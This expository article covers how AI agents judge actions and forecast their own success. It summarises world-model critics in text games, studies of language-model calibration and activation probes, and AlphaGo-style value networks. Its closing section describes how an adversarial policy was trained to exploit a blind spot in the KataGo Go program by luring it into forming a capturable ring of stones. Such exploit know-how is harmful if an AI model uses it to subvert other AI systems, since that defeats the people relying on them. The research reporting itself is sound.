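With a world model, a system can look ahead without touching the real environment. For each candidate action $a$, the world model predicts what the environment will show next. The system adds the prediction to the current state to form a predicted next state $\hat s'$, and the critic values it:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = V(\hat s')$$

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. Its method, WM-PPO, extends PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy and a critic together. The only reward is 1 for finishing the task within 40 steps, so the critic's value estimates the probability of success.

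The first experiment tested whether a partly trained policy's critic could help choose the policy's actions. At every step the policy proposed four actions, and the agent chose among them in one of several ways.

| How the agent chose | Games completed |
|---|---|
| One sampled action | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
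| Critic's value of the next state, predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic's value of the real next state, from a copy of the game | 70.4% |

Taking any action that would immediately finish the game, and voting when no such action existed, gave 59.5%, so most of the critic's benefit came from judging intermediate states.

The world model predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer, which can't be known in advance. These objects affect the choice of action. When the critic was given real next states, hiding newly revealed objects from it lowered success from 70.4% to 59.1%.

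### How a weak ranker can still help

The critic behind these gains was unreliable at comparing most pairs of actions. Gao and colleagues took pairs of actions from the same state and estimated each action's chance of success by continuing from it three times. Among the 195 pairs whose estimates differed, the critic ordered only 57% correctly. It was 53% accurate on the half of these pairs where its two values were closest, and 71% accurate on the quarter where they were furthest apart. It correctly ordered 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded all three times and the other failed all three times.

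An invented example shows why that can be enough. Suppose an agent faces ten choices between two actions. In nine of them, the actions differ by 0.01 in their chance of success, and the critic picks the better one 53% of the time. In the tenth, they differ by 0.5, and it picks the better one 92% of the time. Its overall accuracy is only 57%, but most of its errors are on choices that barely affect the chance of success. Following a critic with accuracy $p$ on a pair that differs by $d$ raises the chance of success by $(p - 0.5)\,d$ on average, compared with a coin flip. That comes to 0.0003 for each of the nine minor choices and 0.21 for the tenth.

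The 57% is probably also an underestimate of the critic's accuracy, since three continuations give a noisy estimate of which action was really better.

### Checking the forecasts against real outcomes

WM-PPO uses these comparisons to train the policy, so the finished policy can act without the world model or the critic. In a preliminary test, one round of training on the critic's preferences, with no reward from the game, raised the policy's success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on majority votes instead resulted in a 56.9% success rate.

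Training on every comparison would also teach the policy the critic's mistakes, so the method includes a gate that sets how much weight each comparison gets. For every training task, the policy plays one main attempt. It then replays that attempt three times, each time up to a randomly chosen step, where it tries a different action and plays on to the end. Each successful branch gives two actions from the same state, with a real outcome for both. The pair scores +1 if only the action the critic preferred led to success, −1 if only the other one did, and 0 if the outcomes were the same.

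The gate sorts these pairs into three groups by the size of the gap between the critic's two values. It gives each group a weight based on its average score $g$ over the $n$ pairs from the previous four rounds of training:

$$w = \frac{n}{n+40} \cdot \frac{g}{0.05}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

A group with fewer than 20 pairs gets no weight. Suppose a group has 100 pairs, and the preferred action did better in 9, worse in 6 and equally well in 85. Then $g = 0.03$ and the weight is about 0.43. If the preferred action had done worse more often than better, the weight would be zero.

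The weight controls two additions to ordinary PPO. The first makes the preferred action more likely and the policy's other proposals less likely. The second moves the critic's value for the current state toward the average of its values for the predicted next states. The critic still trains mainly on real outcomes.

The trained policy completed 87.5% of ALFWorld games, compared with 63.5% for ordinary PPO with about the same number of real steps. In ScienceWorld, a harder text game of elementary science experiments, it completed 52.9% of tasks, compared with 39.3% for PPO, but used 13% more real steps. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

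Some of the gain came from the branches themselves. PPO with the same branches but no predictions reached 78.5% on ALFWorld and 40.8% on ScienceWorld. The branches may therefore explain more than half of the improvement on ALFWorld, where results varied widely between runs, but very little of it on ScienceWorld. The margin over the best competing training methods was also much smaller, with scores of 87.5% against 87.2% on ALFWorld and 52.9% against 46.5% on ScienceWorld.

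The gate mattered in the one ScienceWorld run that tested it. When every comparison got full weight, success rose fastest at first but then grew no faster than with ordinary PPO. Late in training, when only one of two actions succeeded, the critic had preferred the successful action 84% of the time in the group with the largest gaps, and little more than half the time in the other groups.

WM-PPO used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary PPO. Its training also requires tasks with observable outcomes that can be restarted from the same point, so it can work without feedback only after a training period with plenty of feedback.

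### Are the predictions necessary?

A system could skip the world model and score each action directly. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a network to estimate $Q$ from real outcomes. It reached 84.4% on ALFWorld and 46.1% on ScienceWorld. The version of WM-PPO that differed only in how it valued actions reached 88.4% and 47.2%, so predicting the next state helped a little.

Other studies have found even less benefit. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, gave agents that operate desktop software perfect predictions of what their actions would do. For each of three candidate actions, they carried out the action in the real program, saved screenshots of what followed, and restored the program to its earlier state. A judge then used the screenshots to choose an action. When the agent also had a tutorial for the task, the screenshots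 made no significant difference. Without a tutorial, seeing two steps ahead raised the success rate from 43.8% to 48.0% with a limit of 15 steps, and from 47.4% to 50.6% with a limit of 50.

Another language model classified 2,116 failures. Most often, the agent had failed to recognise whether the task was complete. The next most common problem was that the judge could not tell which of the futures it was given made progress.

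In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to consult an exact simulator. Some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse on average with it than without it.

In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank actions in phone apps without using predicted screens. The model raised success rates by 5.8 to 16.4 percentage points and did better than looking ahead with a world model. The researchers argue that a world model should be judged by how much it improves choices over a good direct ranking.

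The evaluators probably explain much of the difference between these results and WM-PPO's. Gao and colleagues' critic was trained on the outcomes of the policy's own attempts, whereas the desktop judges and the agents with a simulator were general models following a prompt. Predicting the next screen accurately helps little if the evaluator can't judge whether that screen is closer to the goal.

### How later events change the judgment

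An evaluator can misjudge an action even when it has a correct view of the next state. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, studied decision models, which answer multiple-choice or yes/no questions with probabilities instead of text. In one ALFWorld attempt, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The policy put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. The researchers asked a decision model named JEV whether each action had helped achieve the goal, and varied how much of what happened afterwards they showed it.

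| What JEV had seen | Putting the cold mug away | Going to the microwave | Opening the microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events up to the action | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The action's immediate result as well | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| The whole attempt | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

A one-step world model would supply an action's immediate result, and here that result made the premature action look better. Over 167 attempts, an action moved an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking once its immediate result was visible, and 3.30 places once the whole attempt was visible.

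JEV made the same mistake when it chose actions itself. When it was at the destination with an object that still had to be heated or cleaned, it gave a probability of 63.8% to putting the object down and only 14.6% to working on the missing step. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, the probability of working on the missing step rose to 77.6%. JEV could therefore identify the necessary step, but it favored placing the object, an easier part of the goal, when the goal included it.

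The wording of the question also affects the scores. When the model could see the whole attempt and was asked whether the task would succeed, it gave nearly the same score to every action, because all of them belonged to an attempt with one outcome. Actions that completed part of the task scored only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing. When the model was asked whether the action had helped, the difference was 0.36.

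Liu, Zhu and colleagues then added JEV's scores to the rewards used to train a small policy. The policy completed 82.9% of ALFWorld tasks when JEV was given whole attempts and scored whether each action had helped. It completed 78% to 79% when JEV was given only the events up to each action. An earlier study had reported 72.8% for training on outcomes alone. Scores given at the moment of decision therefore helped, but less than scores given afterwards. JEV itself completed only 42.9% of the tasks. The researchers consider such models better suited to scoring finished attempts than to filtering actions as they happen.

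A critic trained on many finished attempts can provide some of the benefit of hindsight before an action is taken. In ALFWorld tasks where an object must be heated, cooled or cleaned before it is put away, the policy trained with WM-PPO put the object away too early in 17% of the attempts in which it picked the object up, compared with 41% for ordinary PPO.

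## Can a language model tell in advance whether it will succeed?

The billing agent has to decide whether to take the job before it has any patches to compare, and that decision depends on how well the model can estimate its own abilities.

### From trivia questions to whole tasks

Early work predicted success on single questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. Each model answered every trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained an extra output on the model to predict the label from the question alone.

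On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Its discrimination often transferred to other tasks better than its calibration did. After training on trivia alone, it separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.93, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other kinds of task to the training data reduced the Brier score to 0.042. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have had by always answering 0.5.

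The model's forecasts responded to relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

To test whether P(IK) reflects anything specific to a model, the researchers compared two equally capable models trained on different text. Each model's P(IK) averaged 0.46 to 0.48 on questions that only it could answer and 0.41 on questions that only the other could answer, so the forecasts contained a small amount of self-knowledge.

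Kaddour and colleagues use P(IS) for the chance that an agent will succeed at a whole task. It depends on the agent's ability, whereas the chance that a proposed experiment will work also depends on the idea. Because P(IS) covers every step of the task, small risks add up. If a patch needs four edits and each independently has a 90% chance of going right, the whole patch works only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time.

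### How accurate are forecasts made before starting?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model read a task, estimated its chance of success without solving it, and wrote the program in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

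Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models were not reliably better calibrated or better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The Claude family was an exception, as its stronger models were less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROC. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

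*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for terminal work. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone, and the paper compared these forecasts with the results of up to 32 real attempts per task. As a baseline, the last column below gives $p(1-p)$, the Brier score from always forecasting the model's overall success rate $p$.

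| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | Brier score | Brier score of a fixed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

GLM-5.2 was the best calibrated, but its forecasts were slightly less accurate than giving every task the same fixed probability. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from its forecasts would lower its Brier score by the square of that amount, to roughly 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26 for the three models. The corrected forecasts would be about as accurate as the fixed ones. The models may therefore be poor at distinguishing tasks they will complete from tasks they will fail, but the study did not report AUROC, and forecasts can rank tasks well and still have a poor Brier score if they are too extreme.

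The worst example of the problem is a task from a harder set, on which GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Models also overestimate how well they will do on tasks that combine several subjects. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them open-weight, on 112 tasks that each required skills from two domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%. These figures again measure calibration, not discrimination.

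### Sound choices from wrong probabilities

An agent that reasons correctly from overconfident forecasts can still lose money. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task. A model that accepted a contract earned \$1 for a correct program and lost \$1 for an incorrect one, and declining cost nothing. The tasks came from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. The experiment used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

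For an agent that cares only about average profit, equal stakes again put the threshold for accepting at 0.5. A contract with a probability of success $p$ earns it $2p - 1$ dollars on average. Suppose such an agent receives ten offers and makes these invented forecasts:

| Stated chance of success | Contracts | Tasks it can actually solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 2 |

The agent accepts all ten and expects to earn $4 \times 0.8 + 6 \times 0.4 = 5.60$ dollars. It solves five, fails five and earns nothing. If it used the actual success rates, 0.75 and 0.33, instead of 0.9 and 0.7, it would accept only the first four contracts and earn \$2. The AUROC is 0.70 either way, so the improvement comes entirely from calibration.

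The models in the experiment behaved much like this agent. Their decisions closely matched their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high. Even after repeated failures, all the models kept predicting success more than half the time on average, although the prompt had told them to treat past failures as signs of overconfidence.

Some models nevertheless learned to make money. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated probabilities of success fell only slightly, but it accepted contracts only when the probability was well above 50%, so the slight drop led it to decline many more. It did not get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

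Barkan and colleagues used such thresholds to calculate each model's loss aversion. Suppose a model with no profit so far is indifferent to a contract at $p = 0.8$. If its present position has a value of 0 and gaining a dollar has a value of 1, then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times u(-1) = 0$, so $u(-1) = -4$, and losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. In the ten-contract example, an agent with this threshold would accept the same four contracts as a calibrated agent with a threshold of 0.5. Caution can offset overconfidence, but only if the two happen to be about the same size.

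Success would probably be harder to predict on real work than on these contracts, because the researchers selected tasks that every model solved or every model failed. This left out most tasks of medium difficulty.

Wang argues instead that models make bad decisions because they have some information about their weaknesses but fail to use it. In his experiment, models worked on two-part tasks, and he measured how often they attempted a part in one of their weak subjects and got it wrong. The rate was 60.0% without help and 60.5% when a model was given its past scores by subject. Telling the model to act on those scores lowered the rate to 51.4%, and having an outside program send parts in weak subjects elsewhere lowered it to 14.3%.

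Much of that last drop is automatic, since a model can't fail a part it never attempts. The model would also have succeeded on about 39% of the parts the outside program took away. The program still helped overall, raising the share of successes from 37.3% to 47.5% when whoever received the work was right only half the time.

The two experiments may be compatible. Barkan and colleagues asked for a probability and a decision about the same task in the same reply, which makes consistency easy. Wang's models had to apply a general score for a subject to a particular problem, and they mostly did not use the score unless the prompt specified how.

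### Does starting the work improve the forecast?

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, on each issue. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting.

The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on issues they would go on to fix. It later fell below its starting point as their confidence rose on the issues they would fail too. It recovered for several of them when they were asked to reflect on the submitted work. Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) ended with a significantly higher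 AUROC than they started with. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

Kaddour and colleagues studied 100 harder issues from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines in about four files. A fresh copy of the model made the forecast. It could read the project's files but not run code. The table gives the average forecast, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Issues fixed | Before the attempt | With the finished patch | With the patch, told to find bugs |
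|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the patch, but the estimates are imprecise because there were so few successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The consistent direction across models suggests that seeing the patch may make forecasts worse, but the study doesn't establish this.

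Seeing a plausible patch could make the model's forecast less accurate if the patch distracts it from what makes the task difficult. One issue involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the model predicted a 45% chance of success and listed the main risk as not having the setting's exact internal name. After it saw a tidy patch, its forecast rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

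Forecasts made partway through an attempt can be too low. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%, closer to its success rate, but its AUROC stayed near 0.53 because its confidence fell almost as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned some attempts that were going to succeed.

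In some settings, forecasts do improve as a task proceeds. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models, which take both images and text, on simulated household tasks. The models' forecasts of the final outcome became more accurate as the work went on, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had already done. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed cases where something they had achieved was undone.

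The difference from coding may come from what the model can observe. A household agent can usually see whether the cup is on the table, but a coding agent that can't run its patch sees only the code it wrote, and an incorrect patch can look just like a correct one.

### Does looking for bugs help?

Telling models to search for flaws before forecasting success reduced overconfidence in all three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. In one case, a patch that turned out to fail added a single line so that a library catalogue would return a new kind of identifier. A model reviewing the patch in the ordinary way gave it an 85% chance of success. A model told to look for problems traced the data further, found that a later function would still drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

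However, a lower average forecast doesn't prove that reviewers are finding more real bugs, because when most patches fail, lowering every forecast also improves calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the new instruction lowered forecasts for working and broken patches. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drops were almost the same, at 11 and 12 percentage points, so the instruction had lowered the model's forecasts without making it better at telling working patches from broken ones.

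Simple recalibration reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error more than the bug-finding instruction did. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and success rates across groups of similar forecasts. Fitting a curve from the model's ordinary forecasts to the observed outcomes reduced it from 0.42 to 0.01, while the instruction reduced it only to 0.30. Neither method made the model better at telling good patches from bad ones.

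The instruction may have helped the other two models more. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts fell by 18 points for broken patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. Both models' AUROCs also rose, but neither increase was statistically significant.

Asking several models doesn't automatically solve the problem either. Before the attempt, all three agreed on whether a patch would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those predictions were right. When told to look for bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Favouritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a small test of 25 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT's patches higher forecasts than its own.

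### Can training on real outcomes improve the forecast?

All these forecasts came from prompting. A model can also learn from how its attempts turn out, as Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, showed with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, in the household text game ALFWorld. At every step, the model stated its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the attempt ended with outcome $Y$ (1 or 0), each step earned a reward for accuracy:

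$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success is $p$ and the model states $c$, the average reward is $1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$. This is highest when $c = p$, so exaggerating lowers the reward. For example, if the true chance is 0.2, the average reward is 0.84 for stating 0.2, 0.75 for stating 0.5, and 0.35 for stating 0.9. Hathidara tested four variants of this reward, each with a small extra term that discouraged the model from giving extreme or identical answers.

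Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Although 20% of attempts succeeded, only about 6% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failed attempts lasted longer. A constant prediction of 6% would have had a calibration error close to zero.

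The agent also got better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Its AUROC on the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A comparison model that learned to state its confidence in the right format, but was not rewarded for accuracy, reached only 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent played no better or worse than before. The AUROC of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose less, from 0.70 to 0.73.

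Hathidara restricted this comparison to early steps because later ones can make a forecaster look better than it is. Failed attempts run longer, so a high step number is a sign of failure. A rule that simply lowered the score at each step did at least as well as the trained model's confidence over whole attempts, but no better than chance over the first three steps.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

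A predictor can achieve a high AUROC just by recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only fixed properties of each task. That is as good as some systems that monitor the agent as it works. Such a predictor can help decide which issues to hand to a person, but it can't show which of two attempts at the same issue is going better.

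Hathidara separated these abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. On this measure, the untrained model had an early AUROC of 0.61, and the trained versions scored between 0.59 and 0.66, with no clear improvement. The model had learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. In TextWorld, another set of text games, the model also improved somewhat at predicting the outcome of individual attempts. Its same-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.13). Hathidara trained each version only once, so these smaller differences could change in another run.

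A model has more information when it judges a finished attempt than when it predicts success in advance. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B score 32 of its own attempts at each terminal task and pick the best. This raised its success rate from 42.0% to 54.2%, while a perfect judge would have raised it to 85.0%. When GLM-5.2 chose from the same attempts, the success rate was 64.6%. Qwen3.5-9B therefore passed over many working solutions that a stronger judge could recognize.

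Models may have similar trouble choosing between ways of working. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), gpt-oss-120b estimated its chance of solving mathematics problems in one direct attempt. The paper found that language models can predict the risk of failure but struggle to predict which form of collaboration between models will help.

### Reading the forecast from inside the model

The forecasts so far are numbers that a model writes out. Researchers can also look for signs of success in its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did this before the model had produced any output. They recorded the activations $h$ at the end of the question and trained a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

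$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on questions where they already know whether the model succeeded. On mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for the 7B version when each model gave its single most likely answer. Predictors that used only the words of the question reached 0.64 and 0.68.

The probes' scores also predicted failures better than ratings of how hard students found the same problems. This suggests that the activations reflect what is difficult for the model, not only what is difficult for people.

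The signal weakened as a model reasoned for longer. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 92.0% at its highest, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information was probably still present in a form that a weighted sum couldn't detect. For programming problems, the probes scored about 0.9 on two small Qwen coding models, but predictions based only on the words of the problem scored about 0.85.

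Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes' imperfect rankings of questions to decide which of several models should answer each one, and matched the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at 70% lower cost. They measured how well the probes ranked questions but not whether the probes' probabilities were calibrated. The probes can't distinguish between attempts at the same question, because the activations before the first word are the same for every attempt.

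Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, instead used activations from the whole attempt. Their score therefore evaluates completed work, though a system could still apply it before submitting. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on terminal, database and Python tasks. One of their two methods averages the activations at the points where the agent chose its actions, and the other tracks how the activations change during the attempt.

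An activation method had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task, between 0.70 and 0.84, but the lowest calibration error in only three. On Python tasks with DeepSeek-Coder, a score based on the probabilities of the agent's words had a calibration error of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, so it gave almost no indication of which attempts had worked. The better activation method had a calibration error of 0.040 and an AUROC of 0.78.

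## How well do learned evaluations work in games?

Programs that play board games judge their own actions far better than the language models described so far. The best-studied game is Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

### Learning to predict the winner

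In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go without a handicap. It relied partly on a value network, which estimates the result of a game from the current position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If the chance of winning is $p$, the value is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, or a 10% chance of winning.

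Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained the value network on human games from an online Go server. Their data contained 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 games, or about 184 positions per game. Successive positions differ by a single stone, and every position in a game comes with the same result. The network could therefore reduce its training error by recognising a game and recalling who had won it. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. (These are not Brier scores, because the results are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.)

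To fix this, the researchers generated more than 30 million games of self-play. In each game, a policy that imitated human players made the opening moves up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and a stronger policy then played both sides to the end. The researchers kept only one position from each game, the one right after the random move, and paired it with the game's result. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, though the two test errors may not be directly comparable because the second network was predicting self-play games. A critic for coding agents could memorise in the same way if its training data had many steps from few attempts.

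AlphaGo's value network estimates the result of a game in which AlphaGo's own policy plays both sides, rather than the result of perfect play. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as playing out 100 games with that policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo was strongest when it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. Its Elo rating was 2,890 with both, 2,416 with simulated games alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.

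### One move, step by step

Later versions dropped the simulated games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to other games with AlphaZero. Both programs use one network with two outputs: a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, and a value $v$ for the position. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss is

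$$\mathcal{L} = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term moves the value toward the game's actual result $z$. The second moves the probabilities toward $\pi_a$, which reflects how often a search tried each move.

This search, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs hundreds of simulations before each real move. Suppose the program is choosing between moves A and B and has run 16 simulations so far. It expresses values as chances of winning, from 0 to 1. Each new simulation has three stages.

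The first is selection. The simulation follows the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + 1.25\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found after the move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N(s)$ is the number so far from this position. The second part is a bonus for moves that look promising but that the search has rarely tried. (The full formula has another term that matters only in very large searches.)

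| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Simulations so far | 12 | 4 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Bonus | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The simulation follows B, even though B has the lower average. It then applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view to pick a reply, and continues until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree.

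In the evaluation stage, the network assesses this new position once. Suppose it gives the program a 0.88 chance of winning from there.

In the backup stage, the search includes this value in the average of every move that led to the position. The average for B becomes $(4 \times 0.58 + 0.88)/5 = 0.64$, so the next simulation follows B again. If the next positions under B are worse, its average will drop and the search will return to A.

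At the end of its search, AlphaGo plays the move it tried in the most simulations. Silver, Huang and colleagues chose this rule over playing the move with the highest average value because it is less sensitive to outliers. AlphaGo might therefore play B even though the network initially gave A a probability of 70% and B 30%.

AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for its network alone, always playing the most probable move. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Because chess allows draws, AlphaZero's value in chess is an expected result, not a probability of winning, so a value of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing.

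### Why games suit this method

AlphaZero can look ahead safely because it has the exact rules of the game, but an accurate learned model can replace them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) showed this with MuZero, which follows the same three stages but uses a neural network to move from one simulated position to the next. Unlike the world models for text games, which predict what the agent will observe, MuZero's model predicts only the rewards, values and move probabilities used in the search. Its internal representation of a position therefore doesn't have to resemble a board.

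In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. It also played about as well as a program that used the real rules when both searched for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. But in Atari video games, searching beyond about 100 simulations per move did not help. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

Games also provide almost unlimited data with reliable labels. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and the rules determined the winner of each one. The billing agent gets a single result, a week after it submits its patch, and a research team choosing a project may wait months for a result that people interpret differently.

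Search can correct a network's wrong initial evaluation of a position before the program acts. But search evaluates new positions with the same network, so it may not correct an error that the network makes across a class of positions.

### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could feed positions to a fixed copy of KataGo's network and get the outputs, but it had no access to the weights.

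Training the adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move. The researchers estimate that this version is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

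The adversarial policy wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the policy then surrounds and captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can still predict a win with high confidence many moves after its position is beyond saving.

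One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

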